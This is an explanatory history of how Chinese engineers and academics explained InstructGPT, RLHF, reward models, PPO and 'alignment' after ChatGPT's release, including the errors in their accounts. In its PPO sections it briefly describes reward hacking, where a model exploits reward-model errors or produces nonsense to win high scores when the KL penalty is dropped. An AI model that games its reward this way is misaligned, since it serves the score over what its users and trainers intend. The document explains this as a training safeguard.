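# Chinese explainers of InstructGPT and RLHF after ChatGPT, December 2022 to 2023

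## Who explained ChatGPT to Chinese engineers, and what did they have to work from?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational AI system, on 30 November 2022. Over the next few months, Chinese researchers and engineers in language technology wrote long explanations of how OpenAI had trained it. Some appeared on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and others as web pages, slides, university reports, lectures and journal articles. OpenAI had not published a technical paper on ChatGPT, so the writers relied on its short announcement and on its March 2022 paper about InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions.

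A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It continues text and may not answer a question at all. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* described it as using reinforcement learning to optimise a language model directly with human feedback. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the early recipe into three stages: SFT, training a reward model to score answers,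 and optimising the language model against those scores. Developers now treat RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, but in the winter of 2022 Chinese writers had to explain these three stages.

### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in two paragraphs. The company used RLHF, as it had for InstructGPT, but with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had recast as dialogue, and used the mixture for SFT. It then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI built reward models from the rankings and tuned ChatGPT against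 them with the PPO algorithm. It repeated this process several times.

An engineer who wanted to repeat the work would have found little else to work from. OpenAI identified the starting point only as a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. The post doesn't give the parameter count, the training settings, or the number of conversations or trainers. Its three references cover summarising text with human feedback, over-optimisation of reward models, and bounties for finding harms in algorithms.

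That left the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT (兄弟模型, "brother model", in its Chinese version of the post). It said that the methods were the same and named only one difference, which was in the data. The explainers therefore had good reason to rely on the paper for the procedure, but much less reason to rely on it for the data. Some writers were open about how little information they had. In *A Brief Overview of ChatGPT*, a journal article in English, Wu, He and colleagues wrote that they had drawn their account of the core techniques from "limited open-accessed resources".

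### Using ChatGPT from mainland China

Officially, the explainers and their readers could not use ChatGPT. About a week after the release, Ben Jiang reported from Beijing for the South China Morning Post that OpenAI did not offer the service in China and that registration required a foreign phone number. ChatGPT was still a popular topic on Chinese social media, and users who had reached it through a virtual private network (VPN) were sharing screenshots of their conversations. On 11 February, Ye (2023) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, that residents of China could not create OpenAI accounts, though VPNs and foreign phone numbers helped some of them get around the restriction.

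At this stage, OpenAI itself restricted access to ChatGPT from China. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political and internet freedom, noted in early 2023 that the Great Firewall, the Chinese state's system for filtering foreign websites, did not yet block ChatGPT. Users needed a foreign phone number, which they could buy cheaply. *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) reported that one retailer sold American numbers for 5.5 yuan (about 80 US cents) and Indian ones for less than one yuan, while a service on the messaging app WeChat charged one yuan to pass a question on to ChatGPT. The authorities were already becoming less tolerant. Chinese media had reported in February that they had ordered large technology firms, including WeChat's owner Tencent, to cut access to ChatGPT on their platforms.

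Ye found that the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT were "relatively accessible" in China, and that firms there were building them into their own products. This gave determined engineers another way to test how the models behaved, but neither this access nor a VPN let them find out how OpenAI had made the models.

### The texts, from December 2022 to April 2023

Zhihu suited this kind of writing. It began as a question-and-answer site, but its users also publish long signed articles, which they can collect into a column (专栏). Articles can include formulas and code, and readers can comment below them. However, several of the most substantial explanations were published elsewhere, and one of the earliest came from abroad.

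Yao Fu (符), Hao Peng (彭) and Tushar Khot (2022) published their explainer on Notion, a note-taking service that lets users make pages public. They finished the English original at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, on 11 December 2022, eleven days after ChatGPT's release. Fu then translated it into Chinese with Zhijiang Guo of the University of Cambridge, finishing on 18 December. According to the acknowledgements, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Dartmouth College commented on the first draft, and the final draft went to readers at the Allen Institute, New York University and Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories.

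ChatGPT had far exceeded what specialists expected of such models, and the essay's authors wanted to know where its abilities came from, so they traced the GPT-3.5 series back through its earlier versions. They also hoped that the essay would serve as a roadmap for "the community's ongoing efforts of reproducing GPT-3.5"; in the Chinese version, the community became the open-source community (开源社区). Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Chinese readers had a text meant for people who wanted to build such a model. Unlike a Chinese rendering of OpenAI's post, it was a translation of the translator's own new argument.

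A more modest kind of explainer was the paper reading, in which someone works through a single publication, often for a seminar. *InstructGPT* (2023), a Chinese slide deck from February 2023, is an example. It opens with a table comparing the dates, sizes and training data of six models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT, and its Chinese sentences keep English terms such as "baseline" and "prompt dataset". The table gives ChatGPT's size as six billion parameters, a figure that does not appear in OpenAI's post but matches the middle of the three InstructGPT models. In a more useful entry, under GPT-3.5, the compiler fairly complains that later papers don't distinguish exactly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when they name a baseline.

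Peng Qi, who worked at the American grocery-delivery company Instacart, gave an hour-long online talk, *Fundamentals for ChatGPT* (Qi, 2023), on 17 February. Peking University's mathematical research centre announced the talk two days ahead, and Qi promised an overview of the history, basic concepts and uses of large language models. Hu (胡) (2023) lectured at the Sichuan University library on 8 March, starting with ChatGPT's popularity and then covering what was new in it. Hu's slides show search interest in ChatGPT peaking on 7 February 2023, the day the search company Baidu announced a rival. This timing may help explain why so many Chinese explanations date from February and March, when the audience had grown well beyond specialists.

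*ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT research report"; Che (车), Yang (杨) and colleagues, 2023), dated 6 March, was the fullest of these explainers and combined many technical publications into one account. Eighteen teachers and students drafted its seven chapters at the Harbin Institute of Technology's natural language processing institute, and Wanxiang Che edited the whole. The section on RLHF takes up about two of its more than eighty pages. A thirteen-page chapter covers parallel computing, deployment and model compression, and another describes data, including how to construct an instruction dataset. Those two chapters may have been more useful than the rest to a team with a model to train.

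Che and colleagues had evidently used ChatGPT as well as read about it, since they printed a set of failures from a test on 24 February. When asked how Lin Daiyu uprooted a willow tree, ChatGPT called this a famous scene in *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Lin is the frail heroine of that novel, and it is a brawny monk in a different novel who uproots the tree. ChatGPT also described Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren as two different men, although Lu Xun was Zhou's pen name. It did better in other trials, such as translating correctly into Serbian, which Che and colleagues said was absent from InstructGPT's instruction data.

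The Harbin group worked from the same few documents on ChatGPT's training as everyone else. Their list of ChatGPT's known problems is close to a translation of the list in OpenAI's post, with four of the five items kept. A small error reveals the copying. OpenAI had blamed the model's wordiness partly on over-optimisation, in which a model is trained so hard to raise its score from the reward model that its answers get worse. The Harbin text instead uses 过拟合 (overfitting), a different fault in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

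In other places they wrote that ChatGPT grew out of code-davinci-002 and that its base model had received extra training on 159 gigabytes of code. OpenAI's post includes neither the model's name nor the figure. Elsewhere they were more careful, writing that OpenAI had developed code models and instruction-following models separately and later merged them, at an unknown time (具体时间不详). They called InstructGPT ChatGPT's "twin brother" (孪生兄弟) on one page and its forerunner (前身) on another. Both are firmer claims than OpenAI's "sibling", and "twin" plays down the change in data that OpenAI had mentioned.

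With eighteen authors writing on a new subject, the Harbin report also used terms inconsistently. It has three Chinese names (指令学习, 指令精调 and 指令微调) for instruction tuning, the training of a model to follow instructions. One passage treats instruction tuning as a separate technique from SFT and RLHF, while another treats RLHF as part of it. The writers also used different words for the "emergent" abilities that appear as models grow. Fu and colleagues chose 突现 and the Harbin authors chose 涌现, so anyone reading both texts had to work out that the two words meant the same thing.

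Academic journals soon followed. The *Journal of Image and Graphics* (中国图象图形学报) received the manuscript of *浅析ChatGPT* (2023) ("A brief analysis of ChatGPT") on 2 March and published it on 16 April. The revised manuscript is dated 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and the published abstract mentions a short comparison with GPT-4.

In *ChatGPT-Techniques-Introduction-for-Everyone*, a Chinese text on GitHub, l294265421 complained that the technical articles published until then all assumed a strong background in language models and reinforcement learning, and offered a gentler, more detailed explanation for a wider public. The complaint is one person's impression, but it fits the texts above, most of which specialists wrote for other specialists.

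### Reposting

Articles spread beyond the sites where they were first published. DataFun, a Chinese community for people who work with data and AI, runs an account that shares technical articles and conference talks. DataFunSummit's *Technical Architecture and Training Process of ChatGPT* excerpts the architecture section of a Zhihu post on ChatGPT's history, principles, technical architecture and industrial future. An English version of the excerpt then appeared on another site, with the Zhihu post's title but without its author's name. By then, the description of each of the three training stages had shrunk to a sentence or two, and InstructGPT had become ChatGPT's "predecessor", alongside GPT-3.5.

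Excerpts like this one reflected an author's choices as well as the facts. The DataFun text prominently features TAMER, a framework from 2008 in which a person watches a learning program and rewards it by hand. OpenAI does not mention TAMER in its post. Che and colleagues discuss it at some length as the origin of RLHF and, like the DataFun text, credit it with faster and cheaper training. One may have borrowed from the other, or both from a third article. They could also have arrived at TAMER separately, since it is well-known work on learning from human reward. Overlaps like this make it unsafe to count every Chinese explanation as an independent reading of OpenAI's papers.

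The Harbin report also circulated publicly. Its title page and preface both carry the notice "for internal reference only" (仅供内部参考), but a full copy ended up on a personal website.

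## How did the explainers describe reward models and PPO, and were they right?

The Chinese explainers relied on the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI further trained GPT-3, its base model of 2020, in three steps. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and chose them partly for how well their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own.

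In the first step, SFT, the contractors wrote example answers. The training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 of them written by contractors and the rest sent in by customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT. The researchers built several prompts from one instruction by swapping the sample questions and answers attached to it, so the set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts. They trained the model on the data 16 times over. By the usual measure it was overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved its reward-model score and its ratings from people.

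The second step used 33,207 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst, and the reward model learned from these rankings. The third step used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with no human answers or rankings. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

### From rankings to a score

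Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from an SFT model. They removed the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and had the network output a single number instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which makes six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. For each pair, the reward model learns by reducing this loss, L:

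$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s_w = r_\theta(x, y_w), \quad s_l = r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other answer. The reward model r_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, gives these answers the scores s_w and s_l. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all pairs in a ranking and over all prompts.

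If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the difference is 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training changes the parameters to raise the scores of preferred answers and lower those of rejected ones.

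The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so the loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The reward model's scores are also rough. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. That is respectable given how often people disagreed, but it leaves many mistakes that a language model can exploit when it is trained to maximize the score.

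### PPO and the KL penalty

In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues treated each prompt as a separate task that ended once the model had given one answer and received one score. PPO makes answers more likely when they score better than expected and less likely when they score worse. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score, and the researchers started it from the reward model. PPO also calculates the ratio of each token's probability after an update to its probability before, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range.

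The quantity that the researchers tried to maximise was:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The language model being trained has parameters φ and gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_φ^RL(y|x). The SFT model, which no longer changes, gives the same answer with probability π^SFT(y|x). E is an average over the data D named beneath it, and the first average is over prompts and the answers that the model being trained has just written. The reward score r_θ comes from step two, with θ now fixed. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the last term, x is a passage of ordinary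 text from the pretraining data D_pretrain, and γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting it.

The table below shows a hypothetical model as its answers earn higher scores, with β set to 0.1 and the pretraining term omitted.

| Stage of training | Score from the reward model | Log of the probability ratio | KL penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
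| Middle | 3.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Late | 4.0 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The late answer has the best score but is worth less than the middle one. A log ratio of 25 means that the trained model is about 72 billion times as likely as the SFT model to write that exact answer. A 100-token answer reaches that ratio if each token is only 28% more likely than under the SFT model.

PPO limits how far the model moves in one update, while the KL penalty reduces its reward as its total distance from the SFT model grows. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so an engineer who used PPO without the penalty would lose the main protection against over-optimisation.

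Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because RLHF had lowered the model's results on some public language tests. Training on ordinary text recovered most of the drop. They also tried a stronger KL penalty instead, but it cut the reward sharply and never fully restored the test results. They called the version with the pretraining term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in the paper normally means this version. Readers of the conference version could easily miss the pretraining term, because the main text gives the formula for the reward model's loss but describes the KL penalty and the pretraining term only in words.

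### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The extra training also took far less computing than training GPT-3 itself, at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest PPO-ptx model against 3,640.

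The safety results were much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and by the researchers' measure it was more biased when asked to be respectful.

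The 85% also depends on who was judging. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, and its customers supplied most of the test questions. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' preferences. But this second group came from the same two companies as the first. More than 96% of the training data was in English, which was relevant to anyone planning a Chinese version.

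### How the explainers taught it

Che and colleagues explained the reward model correctly, describing its pairwise loss in words instead of a formula. They wrote that people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to turn the difference between its two scores into the probability of that choice. This simplifies the labelling, since the contractors ranked several answers at once and the pairs came from that ranking, but the mathematics is the same.

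They also explained the reasons for the KL penalty and the pretraining term correctly, in one sentence each. They wrote that the penalty prevents 过度优化 (over-optimisation). That is the correct term, but their first chapter, drafted by a different though overlapping group, wrongly used "overfitting".

The Harbin section on RLHF is weakest on PPO. It describes a loop in which the model answers, receives a score and updates itself, but doesn't explain how the update works. An engineer could learn from it what the parts were for, but not how to implement the third step, PPO.

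Che and colleagues also misreported one of the paper's experiments. Ouyang and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The Harbin text says instead that the researchers fine-tuned InstructGPT itself on FLAN and T0, so it presents a comparison between two kinds of training data as an improvement from combining them. A team following this account might have spent money on the wrong mixture. The Harbin text then correctly gives the paper's explanation that public datasets contain too few open-ended tasks.

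The February slide deck *InstructGPT* is more mathematical. Its compiler printed both formulas, noted the odd finding about 16 passes through the SFT data, and explained that without the KL penalty, the model will talk nonsense (胡言乱语) to trick the reward model into giving a high score. The last slides go through an open-source RLHF program and count its parameters. A toy language model of 30 million parameters needs a value network and a reward model of about the same size, so the whole system comes to 90 million. This may have been the most useful page in the deck for readers estimating how much memory they would need.

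The slide on PPO has several mistakes, however. The compiler labelled the objective a "loss", which programs minimise, but Ouyang and colleagues maximised this quantity. Someone who implemented the formula as labelled would train the model to earn low scores. A note beside the formula wrongly identifies θ as the parameters of the language model in training. Those parameters are φ, while θ belongs to the reward model, which stays fixed. In notes on the program, the compiler correctly points out that the reward model does not update.

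On the same slide, the compiler describes the pretraining term in two incompatible ways, once as a loss on public NLP datasets that keeps InstructGPT at the state of the art on public tasks, and once, correctly, as mixing in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues used pretraining text, and even then InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests.

Most language specialists had little background in reinforcement learning, so some lecturers taught that first. Bi (毕) (2023), in *基于人类反馈的强化学习* ("Reinforcement learning from human feedback"), a set of seminar slides dated 3 March, covered the basics of reinforcement learning and PPO before ChatGPT. ZOMI, in slides branded with Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, spent one part of a four-part talk on PPO and the simpler policy-gradient methods behind it. Both define reinforcement learning, in almost identical sentences,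 as an agent interacting with an environment and learning a strategy that maximises its reward. The definition is sound, but it suggests a long series of moves, as in a game. Readers have to adjust it for InstructGPT, where the environment is one prompt and the reward model scores one finished answer.

Bi correctly named PPO-ptx as the core of InstructGPT, but wrote on the same slide that ChatGPT used several orders of magnitude more data (数据大了好几个量级) than InstructGPT. OpenAI had mentioned only slight differences in how it collected the data. Two lines higher, Bi used the same phrase for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when the data did increase greatly, and may have extended that pattern to ChatGPT.

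Architecture Digest's *Technical Overview of ChatGPT*, a condensed English version of another article, draws an analogy with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and developers use as training data in place of human ones. It says that repeating the second and third steps strengthens both models and expands the supply of good training data through pseudo-labels.

The analogy explains well why a reward model is worth building. Contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model could then score any number of new, unranked answers to the 31,000 prompts. But unlike a pseudo-label, which normally gives a model something to copy, a reward score contains no better answer, so the language model has to find one by trial and error. The analogy also leaves out the need for more human work. To repeat the two steps, Ouyang and colleagues describe having people compare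 new answers from the improved model, then training a new reward model on those comparisons.

The condensed text omits the KL penalty and the pretraining term, and it claims that the method teaches the model to give unbiased answers, which InstructGPT's results do not support. A shortened version is poor evidence of what its original author wrote, so these faults can be attributed only to the English text. Che and colleagues themselves wrote that RLHF had eased ChatGPT's problems with safety and bias to some extent (一定程度上), but nothing in the InstructGPT tests supports the part about bias. They were more careful a page later, warning that the method makes a model reflect its annotators' preferences and that an unrepresentative group could introduce new bias. The slide deck mentions only that the annotators were 40 contractors selected by a test.

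*InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读* ("A brief reading of InstructGPT/ChatGPT") saw no breakthrough in the model itself and credited the results to careful engineering and extensive work on data. Its author also suspected that OpenAI had left many practical tricks out of the paper. This was a guess, but a plausible one, since the formulas don't show how to keep PPO stable, which a team at Fudan University later studied in detail.

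### Did ChatGPT use TAMER?

The English version of the DataFunSummit text lists the TAMER framework among the techniques ChatGPT uses. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement supports this. Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, and took their own procedure from two later papers on writing style and summarisation.

TAMER belongs in the history of RLHF. Slides for a Stanford course place it under RLHF for decision making, and the February slide deck lists it among papers that preceded the work on language models, citing Hugging Face for the list. In TAMER, as the deck describes it, people score a program's actions, and the program learns a reward model from those scores. InstructGPT also learns a reward model from human judgements, but its contractors ranked complete answers, and PPO then trained the language model using the reward model.

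Che and colleagues called TAMER the theoretical basis of later RLHF work, which is generous but defensible. Their description of TAMER is wrong. They wrote that annotators play both the user and the agent in a conversation and then rank the replies, which is very close to OpenAI's account of collecting data for ChatGPT, but they attributed this procedure to a paper from 2008. Anyone who learned about TAMER from this passage would naturally conclude that ChatGPT used it, although Che and colleagues did not write that.

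The probable cause is that explainers mistook a reading list for a list of components. 慈云数据's *关于 ChatGPT 必看的 10 篇论文* (2024) ("Ten must-read papers on ChatGPT"), a later web page, puts TAMER in the same numbered list as InstructGPT and PPO, and its headings don't distinguish predecessors from components. This page, the DataFun text and the Harbin report all introduce ChatGPT in nearly the same words, as a language model focused on dialogue that gives an intelligent reply to the user's text, and then spell out the abbreviation GPT. Since all three also give TAMER unusual emphasis, they probably have a common source.

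### Did ChatGPT have 6 billion parameters?

This figure comes from the opening table of the February slide deck, which also lists the GPT-3.5 series at up to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from that series, and fine-tuning does not shrink a model. Che and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 models to be on the scale of 100 billion parameters (千亿).

The number most likely came from the reward model. Seven slides after the table, the compiler correctly reports that OpenAI chose a reward model of 6 billion parameters. A misreading on the previous slide may have contributed to the error. The compiler thought that OpenAI had used the reward score to choose one of three fine-tuned model sizes as the final one. Ouyang and colleagues used that score to select the final SFT models, and they trained all three sizes with PPO. A reader who believed that OpenAI had kept only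 one size, and then saw "6B" given as the chosen size on the next slide, could easily have attached the number to ChatGPT.

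## What did 对齐 (alignment) mean in these texts?

The explainers took their idea of alignment, like the three training steps, from the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues said that the term had long been vague and had several competing definitions. They chose a practical definition, that an aligned model acts on its user's intentions. These include explicit intentions, such as the instruction in the prompt, and implicit ones, such as wanting a true answer. For their tests, they used a definition from earlier research, under which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

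OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless, but narrowed each aim in order to measure it. It judged helpfulness mainly by which answers contractors preferred. To measure honesty, it would have had to compare a model's answers with its beliefs, which it had no way of finding out, so it tested whether the model's statements were true. It first asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this took too much guessing about how someone might use the answer, so it had them look for specific faults such as violent content instead. When the aims conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

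### Chinese words for alignment

对齐 literally means lining things up. Language technologists already used it for matching sentences with their translations, so many writers added a word or two to show what they wanted to line up with what.

The glossary in Fu (符), Peng (彭) and Khot (2022), *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), defines 与人类对齐, "aligning with humans", as getting a machine to produce sentences that fit human expectations and human values. (The glossary comes from a bilingual copy of the December 2022 essay on GitBook, and the copy's owner added some notes.) This definition is narrower than OpenAI's in covering only sentences, but broader in referring to human values, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values".

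In the body of the essay, the word often means something more modest. The English text calls one model "more aligned with humans" because its users don't have to write examples of the task they want done. The Chinese text says the model better fits human expectations (更符合人类的期待). The English text also describes alignment as the original goal of RLHF, and the Chinese text again refers to answers that fit human expectations. Neither Chinese passage uses the word 对齐, so Chinese readers met the idea there without the term.

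Some writers avoided choosing a Chinese term. The blog post *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读*, written when ChatGPT was newly popular, keeps the English verb "align" and explains it as making a model's behaviour 一致 (consistent) with the user's intentions. This is the closest of these versions to OpenAI's own. The related noun 一致性 ("consistency") is more likely to mislead. It is probably the source of the word "inconsistency" in Open Source Linux's *How Does ChatGPT Work?*, an undated English digest that uses the word for problems such as invented facts and harmful bias. A reader could easily think it means that the model contradicts itself.

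Academic reviews settled on longer terms in 2023. *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* ("Key technologies and future directions for large models"; Liu, Hu et al., 2023), a review from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus revised that September, used 人类偏好对齐, "alignment with human preferences". This describes RLHF well, since the contractors supplied preferences. *Large Language Models* (Shu, Li et al., 2024), a Chinese review from Fudan University submitted in April 2023, kept 与人类对齐, "alignment with humans". It treated alignment as a stage of production, with "pretraining + alignment" (预训练+对齐) as the latest of four periods in the history of language models. One passage's list of what alignment improves closely resembles "helpful, honest and harmless", but it begins with 易用性 (ease of use) and 忠诚性 (loyalty or faithfulness). Another passage uses the more usual word for honesty, 诚实性.

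In *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a Chinese survey presented at a conference in Harbin that August, Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University objected to two Chinese terms for alignment. Xiong argued that 价值对齐 ("value alignment") does not specify what has to be aligned, and that 人机对齐 ("human–machine alignment") leaves open whether the machine should adapt to people or people to the machine. Xiong chose "AI对齐" ("AI alignment") instead.

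### Fu's argument: unlocked, not injected

Perhaps the most influential idea in the essay by Fu and colleagues is that alignment training unlocks (解锁) abilities a model already has and does not inject (注入) new ones. They argued that all the abilities were already present in code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained on text and computer code. Their main reason was the small amount of data used for instruction tuning, which for them included both SFT and RLHF. OpenAI had reported only 77,000 instruction examples, while GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens. They added that instruction tuning for Flan-PaLM, a Google model, took only 0.4% as much computing as its pretraining.

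They also compared the models OpenAI derived from code-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002, trained with supervised instruction tuning, was better at tasks described without examples but worse at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, recovered some of that ability and improved further on tasks without examples. ChatGPT seemed to have lost almost all its in-context learning while gaining the ability to keep track of a conversation. Code-davinci-002 still had the best benchmark results, so Fu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning trades performance for alignment.

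They were frank about the weakness of these comparisons. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and researchers could not yet reach ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface to run standard tests. The comparisons relied heavily on the shared experience of people who had tried the models. At the end of the essay, Fu and colleagues graded their main claims:

| Claim | Grade |
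|---|---|
| Training on many kinds of instructions lets a model handle new tasks | Conclusion, supported by at least four papers |
| Complex reasoning comes from training on code | Hypothesis that they tended to believe |
| GPT-3.5 comes from a different large base model than the original GPT-3 | Educated guess |
| All the abilities were already there, and instruction tuning unlocks them | "Strong hypothesis" in English; 比较强的假设, "a fairly strong assumption", in Chinese |

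The essay grades its claims by the evidence for them. A conclusion has plenty of evidence, a hypothesis has some but not enough, and an educated guess has only indirect signs. The English version adds that the unlocking claim is so strong that it is "hard not to believe". The Chinese version omits this and glosses the claim's grade in English as "strong assumption", which can also mean an assumption that requires the reader to accept a lot. The Chinese version is therefore more cautious, though the body of the essay states the claim without qualification in both languages.

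### Can the amount of data settle the question?

The figure of 77,000 is almost certainly the total number of prompts in InstructGPT's three training sets, which is 77,076. Only about a sixth of these prompts came with human-written answers for the model to imitate, so most were not examples in the ordinary sense.

Counting the information in the rankings makes the case for unlocking look stronger. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. All 33,207 rankings together could hold no more than about 77 kilobytes, or some 13,000 words of plain text, which is too little for an encyclopedia's worth of facts. The model must have learned most of its facts, and its command of language, in pretraining.

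However, an ability can take up much less space than a body of facts. The rules of long division fit on a page. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own practice material, so the amount of human data is a poor measure of how much practice it gets. Programs have learned new strategies for Go and Atari games largely by playing and being rewarded. The size of the dataset is good evidence about where a model's knowledge came from, but much weaker evidence about whether training taught it to do something new.

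Fu and colleagues start their comparison from code-davinci-002. They call it the base model in one passage, but elsewhere they write that OpenAI had very likely tuned it on instructions after training it on text and code. If so, some of the abilities they found "already there" could have come from instruction tuning, and comparing the model with its successors cannot separate those from abilities that came from the earlier training.

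They applied the same reasoning about size to code but reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's earlier code model had used more than a quarter as much code as GPT-3 had text, which they thought was enough to inject an ability. Models trained on code also seemed better at chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. They warned that this was only a correlation. Shu and colleagues later gave counterexamples. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, did not show this ability despite training on a large amount of code, while UnifiedQA and Microsoft's KOSMOS had it without much code training.

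### Later research on reinforcement learning

Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, mostly by studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems without using human preferences. The results are therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a model, but they don't directly test what RLHF added to ChatGPT.

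The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a study led from Tsinghua University, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, which is close to what Fu and colleagues had argued. But Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning patterns. This counts against extending the unlocking claim to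 all supervised training.

A base model can also reach a right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, and found gains from training at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for luck by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, they found correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the base model had rarely solved, so luck cannot explain their whole result.

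The clearest evidence for a new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in one step.

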